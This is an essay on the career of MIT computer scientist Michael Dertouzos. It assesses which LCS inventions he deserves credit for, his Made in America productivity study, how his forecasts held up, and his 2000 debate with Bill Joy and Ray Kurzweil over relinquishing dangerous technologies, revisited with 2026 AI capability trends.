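Biographies of Dertouzos usually include a list of inventions. In MIT CSAIL's version, the laboratory's "members and alumni" played an instrumental part in time-shared computers, RSA encryption, the spreadsheet, the NuBus, X, the ARPANET and the Internet. That wording is careful, but popular accounts often claim that LCS invented all of these under Dertouzos, which is wrong for about half of them.

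MIT had a working time-sharing system in November 1961, the year Dertouzos arrived as a research assistant. The laboratory's 1975 brochure, which MIT CSAIL has put online, credits CTSS and Multics to Fano's leadership. Dertouzos inherited the laboratory's reputation and had to work out what it should do next.

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman invented RSA at LCS in 1977, while Dertouzos was director. He had no part in inventing the cipher, though he was close enough to their work to write the paper on privacy homomorphisms with two of them. He can take credit for supporting a group of theorists in a laboratory that depended on defense money and worked mostly on machines and software.

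The spreadsheet is the hardest item on the list to justify. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston met in the early 1970s at LCS, then called Project MAC, which helped train them, but Bricklin got the idea at Harvard Business School, where case studies required repeating the same calculations. The two began experimenting with a prototype in 1978 and founded Software Arts to develop it into VisiCalc, which a separate firm, Personal Software, published.

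Many people outside LCS built the ARPANET, the US network that preceded the Internet. Licklider had proposed an "Intergalactic Computer Network" in 1963, and Robert Taylor, who later ran the same ARPA office, started the project, according to the *Oral history of Robert W. Taylor* (2009). Frank Heart's team at the Cambridge company Bolt Beranek and Newman built the switching computers. One of its engineers, Severo Ornstein, recalls in Harvard Magazine's *Computer science at Harvard in the 1960s and 1970s* that the job looked straightforward but he couldn't imagine why anyone would want such a network. The first machines were connected in 1969, five years before Dertouzos became director. LCS deserves more credit for the Internet than for the ARPANET, because David Clark, a senior researcher there, coordinated the design of the Internet's protocols for most of the 1980s. Vinton Cerf and Robert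 Kahn produced the basic design.

Dertouzos contributed most to X, whose consortium he organized, and probably to the NuBus, since a director would normally have to approve an exchange like the one with Texas Instruments. The list also omits some of the laboratory's best work under him. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali arrived as assistant professors in 1983–84. In 1985, with Charles Rackoff, they introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser and Micali won the 2012 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. Academic departments appoint MIT's professors, so Dertouzos shares the credit for hiring them, but they did the work in his laboratory.

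### Advising Washington and warning about Japan

Dertouzos's CV is the main source for his advisory posts. It is probably accurate about the titles he held, but its claims about his influence warrant more caution.

Under President Carter, Dertouzos chaired a committee on information networks for the Executive Office of the President. MIT News credits the group with redesigning the White House's information systems. Dertouzos said only that it developed an "architecture", or overall plan, for them over two years. In 1978 he also chaired a review of the computers of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

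From 1984 to 1988 he chaired the advisory committee on information processing at DARPA, the agency that paid for more than half of his laboratory's research. His advice on research spending was therefore not fully disinterested. DARPA's advisers were often also its contractors, because few other people knew the field well enough to advise it.

In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build parallel computers that would draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. Dertouzos was already worried about Japanese competition. His CV lists a November 1981 magazine article headlined "Japan May Win U.S. Computer Market by 1990, Expert Warns", and in a talk in Paris in March 1982 he called the project "A Plan for World Supremacy in Informatics". He wanted American companies to pool their long-range research and the federal government to provide more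 money. DARPA started the Strategic Computing Program in 1983, partly in response to Japan, and LCS was soon using money from the program to build its emulation facility.

A group of American computer and chip makers responded by founding the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) to do research that no single member would pay for. Dertouzos spoke at its founding meeting in Orlando in February 1982 and was a founding member of its steering committee. His CV also describes his paper "Software Technology and Computer Architectures by 2000 A.D." as influential in the company's creation. But the paper dates from November 1983, when MCC already existed, so the Orlando talk is more likely to have had that influence.

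MCC opened in Austin, Texas, in 1983. Unlike the X Consortium, it did its own research, and its members had to agree on what to study and who could use the results. It produced some useful technology but not the broad lead over Japan that its founders wanted, and its members voted to close it in 2000. By then the threat from Japan had faded. Japan's Fifth Generation project had ended in 1992 with working parallel machines that few companies wanted, because ordinary computers had improved so quickly, and American firms still dominated the computer market.

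In the 1990s, governments consulted Dertouzos more about networks than about Japan. He was a member of the US delegation to the G7 conference on the information society in Brussels in 1995.

### "Made in America"

Dertouzos's worry about Japan led him to become chairman of the MIT Commission on Industrial Productivity in 1986. The commission was to find out why American companies were losing ground to foreign competitors. He wrote its final report, *Made in America* (1989), with Richard Lester, a nuclear engineer, and Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1987. The book had six translations and more than 300,000 copies in print. Dertouzos lectured on it to manufacturers around the country, and spoke on Japan and productivity to the CIA's Office of East Asian Analysis.

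The commission started with individual industries rather than national statistics. Teams of MIT engineers, economists and other specialists studied eight industries: cars, chemicals, commercial aircraft, consumer electronics, machine tools, steel, textiles, and a group combining semiconductors, computers and copiers. They interviewed hundreds of people at companies in the United States, Europe and Japan and looked for problems that recurred across industries.

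*Made in America* identified six weaknesses in American industry. Companies clung to strategies from the era of mass production and a protected home market. They looked for quick returns, were weak at turning inventions into well-made products, and neglected the training of their workers. Firms cooperated too little with their suppliers and with one another, and government and industry often worked at cross-purposes. For example, Ampex, a Californian company, sold the first practical video recorder in 1956, but Japanese firms spent the next two decades making the machine small and cheap enough for the home, and they won the market.

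Paul Krugman raised a serious objection to this way of thinking in a 1994 essay, "Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession". He argued that countries do not compete as companies do. If Japan becomes more productive, the United States does not go out of business, and it may gain from better and cheaper imports. In his view, American living standards depended almost entirely on productivity at home. One of his main targets was the economist Lester Thurow, who had been a member of the commission.

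*Made in America* already answered much of Krugman's objection. It used productivity as its main measure, along with others such as quality and the speed of innovation, and nearly all of its advice was about how American firms and schools could do better. That advice would hold even without competition from Japan. The objection does more damage to the book's sense of a national contest, which was a large part of its appeal.

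The authors' choice of industries was harder to defend. They focused on manufacturing because, they argued, the country could not export enough services to pay for its imported goods, and manufacturers did most of industry's research. American productivity growth recovered after 1995, and in 2001 the McKinsey Global Institute traced nearly all of the recovery to six sectors. Two of them, semiconductors and computer manufacturing, were among the industries the commission had studied. The other four were retailing, wholesaling, telecommunications and securities trading.

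## Forecasts, human-centered computing and the dispute over intelligent machines

In December 1980 Dertouzos gave a paper called "The Information Marketplace" at a Washington workshop on electronic mail. Zue's memorial at MIT CSAIL summarizes the idea as a worldwide network of hundreds of millions of computers that billions of people would use to buy, sell and freely exchange information.

The Internet is the set of linked networks that carries data between computers, and the Web is a system of linked pages that runs on it. The Information Marketplace is what people do with such a network. It includes gifts as well as sales, and "information work", such as a clerk in one country processing insurance claims for a company in another.

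A network could therefore exist without much of a marketplace. Dertouzos made roughly this complaint in a January 1991 magazine article quoted by Elon University, writing that people used computers mainly in isolation and that the machines communicated through "arcane and arbitrary procedures". He proposed a national information infrastructure that would, for example, let designers and marketers a continent apart plan a product together.

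His best-selling book *What Will Be* (1997) described for general readers how such networks would change their lives. In a passage that Elon University reproduces, he recalled that in February 1995 his laboratory was still inventing "bodynets", which would connect small devices on a person's glasses and belt with others in cars and homes. MIT News and Zue treat the Internet and the Web as the fulfillment of the 1980 vision. But Dertouzos, in *The Unfinished Revolution* (2001), criticized the Web for "voyeurism and exhibitionism" and wrote that the full Information Marketplace was still to come.

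### Two forecasts and their record

Dertouzos's admirers often cite a forecast about home computers that he made to *People* magazine in August 1976, but they disagree about what he predicted. According to MIT News, he predicted a personal computer in every three to four homes by the mid-1990s. Zue gives the figure as three out of every four homes, and a friend wrote only of "many homes" in a tribute. Afflictor's *Will The Computer Eventually Be As Common As The Typewriter?*, a blog post that reprints part of the interview, contains no figure for homes. The closest statement in it is that a home computer should cost about as much as a big color television in 10 or 15 years.

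Whether the forecast was right depends on which of the two figures is used. According to Newburger's *Computer Use in the United States* (1999), the Census Bureau found that 8.2% of American households had a computer in 1984, 15.0% in 1989, 22.8% in 1993 and 36.6% in 1997. A straight line between the last two figures gives about 30% for 1995. The MIT News version, one home in three to four, is 25% to 33%, so it is almost exactly right. Zue's is far too high, since the share was only 51% in August 2000, according to International Information Programs, and 79% in 2015, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*. Zue probably misread "3-4 homes" as three-quarters of homes, and so cited an inaccurate forecast as proof of Dertouzos's foresight.

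Other parts of the interview have held up well. Dertouzos described a computer that would select news for him based on his interests in Greece, computers and music. He called two-legged robots a "romantic notion" but expected wheeled ones to vacuum floors and mow lawns. He also described a machine that would cook chateaubriand from instructions on a card, which has been slower to arrive.

*The Unfinished Revolution* includes a longer forecast, written as a report from the year 2020. In it, 1.5 billion people, nearly 20% of the world's population, use the Information Marketplace, up from under 5% in 2000. About 300 million of them live in India, China and Africa. Information work makes up a quarter of the world economy.

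The actual number of users was about three times as high. ITU (2021), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimated that 4.1 billion people were online in 2019 and that the number grew by 10.2% in 2020, to about 4.5 billion. IndexMundi's *World* page, which uses the same agency's data, lists 59.94% of the world's people as online in 2020.

Dertouzos was cautious because of what he had learned about Nepal, whose economy he and some colleagues had once hoped to expand by 20% through the Internet. They found that even free computers, software and training would not be enough, because only 27% of Nepalis could read and few of those knew English. A 1999 survey by his laboratory found that the biggest recent successes in developing countries came from ordinary telephones. He expected web access by mobile phone to help, but he greatly underestimated how much. He was right that poverty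 would keep many people offline. The ITU found that 96% of the 2.9 billion people still offline in 2021 lived in developing countries.

### Human-centered computing

In the same book, Dertouzos called for *human-centered computing*, in which computers would adapt to people's needs instead of requiring people to adapt to them. He defined it by five technologies, each addressing a familiar complaint.

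| Technology | What it would do | The complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Natural interaction | Let people talk to a computer and hear a useful reply | Huge manuals |
| Automation | Carry out routine tasks without step-by-step commands | Endless typing, and telephone menus |
| Individualized information access | Find material by its meaning, in each person's own terms | "Info-junk" |
| Collaboration | Help people in different places, or at different times, to work together | The limits of e-mail |
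| Customization | Fit the machine to one person's needs | Programs with every feature, to please everybody |

Dertouzos compared the five to a car's gas pedal, steering wheel and brakes, which let people drive without thinking about the engine. Project Oxygen was his attempt to build them. He expected human productivity to triple, so that people could do the same work in a third of the time if they chose. American output per hour rose by only about half between 2000 and 2020.

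Human-centered computing resembles *ubiquitous computing*, an idea Mark Weiser developed at the Xerox research center in Palo Alto. Weiser set it out in *Scientific American* in September 1991, in the same issue as an article by Dertouzos. He wanted to replace the single desktop machine with many small computers in every room, from tabs the size of a note to boards the size of a wall, which people would use without noticing them. Dertouzos also hoped that computers would fade from view, and had told *People* in 1976 that they might be hidden. But Weiser was concerned first with where computers are and how much attention they demand, while Dertouzos was concerned first with how much work they save. Dertouzos would therefore be satisfied with a desktop machine that takes dictation well, though Weiser would not, and would object to a house full of unobtrusive devices that cannot work with one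 another.

He also thought computers had a natural limit, because fear, trust and parental love depend on what he called "forces of the cave", which do not travel over a network. His example was a father who grabs his son by the collar to scold him. If the father is 3,000 miles away, even a perfect simulation of the grip will not frighten the boy, because he knows he can switch it off.

Dertouzos expected some complaints to remain in 2020. In his scenario, old software still piles up in layers, automated procedures sometimes conflict, and programs still suffer from the "fake intelligence fault", which arises when developers try to make a program more helpful by making it seem intelligent. For example, a word processor may take a line that begins with "1." for the start of a list and rearrange the page, and the writer then has to work out what happened and undo it. A simpler program would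 have caused less trouble. Dertouzos objected to pretended intelligence in products and in forecasts for much the same reason, which was that people would rely on an ability that did not exist.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Dertouzos had held the same view of machine intelligence for decades. He told *People* in 1976 that scientists disagreed about whether machines could ever match human beings, and that "Both sides argue from faith; neither from fact." He guessed that computers would get smarter gradually, and more slowly than people predicted. He did not oppose trying, and his *Extended Biography* lists a January 1983 newspaper story, published during his campaign about Japanese competition, headlined "Thinking Computers: MIT's Dertouzos Wants America To Be The First To Build One".

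*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000, drew Dertouzos into a public dispute. Bill Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, since he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but he thought small groups or individuals could misuse these technologies with knowledge alone. Their products might also copy themselves and, unlike a bomb, which explodes once, keep spreading after a single mistake.

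Joy based his timetable for robots on computing power. He had expected the steady improvement of chips to end around 2010, but progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that it could continue for 30 more years, to 2030. Computers would then be a million times as powerful, after 20 doublings at one every 18 months. He thought this might be enough for an intelligent robot, and that a robot able to build improved copies of itself would be only a small step further.

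Joy considered moving into space and building defensive shields, but rejected both. Moving there would leave most people behind, and a shield such as a nanotechnological "immune system" might attack the living things it was meant to protect. He settled on *relinquishment*, giving up certain lines of research because their results could be catastrophic. His precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which the international convention of 1972 extended to other countries. He admitted that checking compliance would be much harder in commercial fields. It would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and trade secrets, and scientists willing to report their own employers.

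### "Not by Reason Alone"

Dertouzos replied in September 2000 with *Not By Reason Alone*, a column in MIT Technology Review. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and forecaster whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, then wrote a letter attacking the column, and the magazine printed the letter and Dertouzos's answer in January 2001 as *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. Both men opposed relinquishment, but they agreed on little else.

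Dertouzos's main premise was that nobody can foresee what research will lead to. MIT built time-sharing to divide the cost of a $2 million processor among many users, and the Defense Department built the ARPANET to avoid buying more computers. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which was not their purpose. Radar, developed for war, became essential to civil aviation. He argued that even hindsight hardly helps, since people still disagree about whether cars have been good for society. Deciding in advance to give up a technology would be harder still, because there would be less evidence to judge it by.

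Kurzweil called this irrelevant. He wrote that people do not need to anticipate every use of biotechnology to see the danger if every college laboratory can make a self-replicating pathogen. That seems right. Dertouzos's examples show that inventors often misjudge what their work will be good for, but a hazard can be easier to identify than a market. Joy's essay contains a counterexample, in which physicists imagined a danger and assessed it by reason before the event. They worried that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, and went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. Joy also agreed that complex systems behave unpredictably, citing bacteria that had become resistant to antibiotics, but he saw this as a reason for caution.

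Dertouzos argued that making chips faster does not make them smarter: "If you move your arms faster you won't get brighter." He saw no technology in research that would make computers intelligent. Kurzweil replied that machines were already getting smarter. He had recently talked with a German speaker through a program that translated both sides of the conversation aloud, which had been impossible a few years earlier. He added that a machine didn't need human intelligence to be dangerous, since computer viruses copied themselves and did damage with very little. He thought skeptics like Dertouzos wrongly assumed that the current pace of change would continue, when it was increasing. Dertouzos's forecast of 1.5 billion users, published the same month, turned out to be a good example of this mistake.

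Dertouzos answered that the exponential growth in chips does not extend to the people who use them. Word processors, he argued, had not produced better writing than that of Descartes or Socrates (who left no writings). He didn't count speech translation as intelligence. His own laboratory had programs that understood spoken English, Spanish and Mandarin, but only on narrow subjects such as the weather or airline bookings. By intelligence he meant the ability to reason with common sense, even imperfectly. He wrote that "we don't know" whether machines would ever have it, and that anyone who claimed to know was stating a belief.

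Dertouzos also thought that imagined dangers could not justify a halt. He called it "tantamount to quackery" to present a conceivable future as a likely one, and in *The Unfinished Revolution* he told readers to worry no more about self-reproducing machines than about a giant asteroid. This comparison is hard to reconcile with his agnosticism, because if nobody knows whether machine intelligence is possible, he could not know that it was as improbable as an asteroid strike.

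Dertouzos also believed that technology would leave the balance of good and evil unchanged. He argued that an axe can build a house or kill a person, and that the proportion of people who would misuse it stays about the same over time. But the proportion matters less than the damage each person can do, which was Joy's central point and one that Dertouzos did not answer. If one person in a million is murderous, a population with axes will suffer some murders, but it may not survive if everyone can make a plague.

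His advice was to continue research but "stay vigilant, ready to stop, when danger is imminent", and to judge when to stop by feeling and faith as well as reason. Kurzweil preferred safeguards such as ethical guidelines, regulation and computer-assisted surveillance to a ban. Dertouzos accepted these safeguards but called them partial remedies. He also told of an airline employee who had assured him that if he was fated to die by aircraft, the plane would find him in his bed. The story undermines his advice, because a fatalist has no reason to be vigilant.

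### The premises in 2026

In *The Unfinished Revolution*, Dertouzos named two discoveries that might change everything: a merger of biology and computing, and machine learning, in which a computer learns from practice and observation instead of following a programmer's instructions. His one guess, "based on no facts whatsoever", was that machine learning might partly succeed sometime in the century. If it did, everyone would have knowledgeable advisers at their side, and these would be the ultimate human-centered systems.

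It took about a quarter of the century. METR, which tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), it put the best system then available at about an hour, mostly on software tasks. The best systems of late 2026 can complete much longer ones. Such systems plainly reason, if imperfectly, which is close to what Dertouzos meant by intelligence. They also weaken his argument that exponential growth stops at the user, because they do much of the work without a user.

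Dertouzos was partly right about speed. Faster chips alone would not have been enough, and better algorithms account for much of the progress. But the progress also depended on enormous growth in computing power, which Joy and Kurzweil were right to see as a warning.

Dertouzos was wrong that the critical technology was nowhere in sight. Today's systems are neural networks, built from units much like the threshold elements in his doctoral thesis. Researchers had known since the 1980s how to train networks with several layers of such units, but they lacked the computing power and data to show how far the method could go.

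Joy's and Kurzweil's arguments also have weaknesses. Kurzweil reported a consensus among nanotechnologists that self-replicating devices would be feasible in the 2020s or earlier, but nobody has built one. A ban in 2000 might have stopped much harmless nanotechnology. It might also have delayed the research behind the messenger-RNA vaccines of 2020, depending on which genetics research it covered.

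### Can anyone recognize imminent danger in time?

That record is the best argument for Dertouzos's rule. Evidence about a danger improves as it gets closer, so people who wait can aim their restrictions at the real problem and keep the benefits of everything else. METR also now charts the abilities of machines month by month, which nobody could do in 2000, and a steady trend gives some warning of what is coming.

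Joy thought there might be too little warning. He wrote that the last step toward a dangerous technology need not be large or difficult, and that the breakthrough could be as sudden as the first cloning of a mammal. Momentum is another problem. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered, when the first test was nearly ready.

The pace of AI progress makes Joy's worry more concrete. METR's 2025 study found that the length of tasks AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024 on. If AI became dangerous once it could complete tasks of a certain length, a system that could manage only an eighth of that length would be three doublings away. That is 21 months at the slower rate, whereas governments usually need years to negotiate a treaty.

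Biologists have shown that a field can stop in time. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in certain gene-splicing experiments, and most of the work resumed under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year. But they paused because of hazards that were still hypothetical, and under Dertouzos's rule they would have carried on. The rule also requires someone to decide that a danger has become imminent and someone with the power to stop the work. Joy proposed inspectors and a scientists' oath, whatever their chances of success, while Dertouzos left the decision to "our full humanity" without assigning it to anyone.
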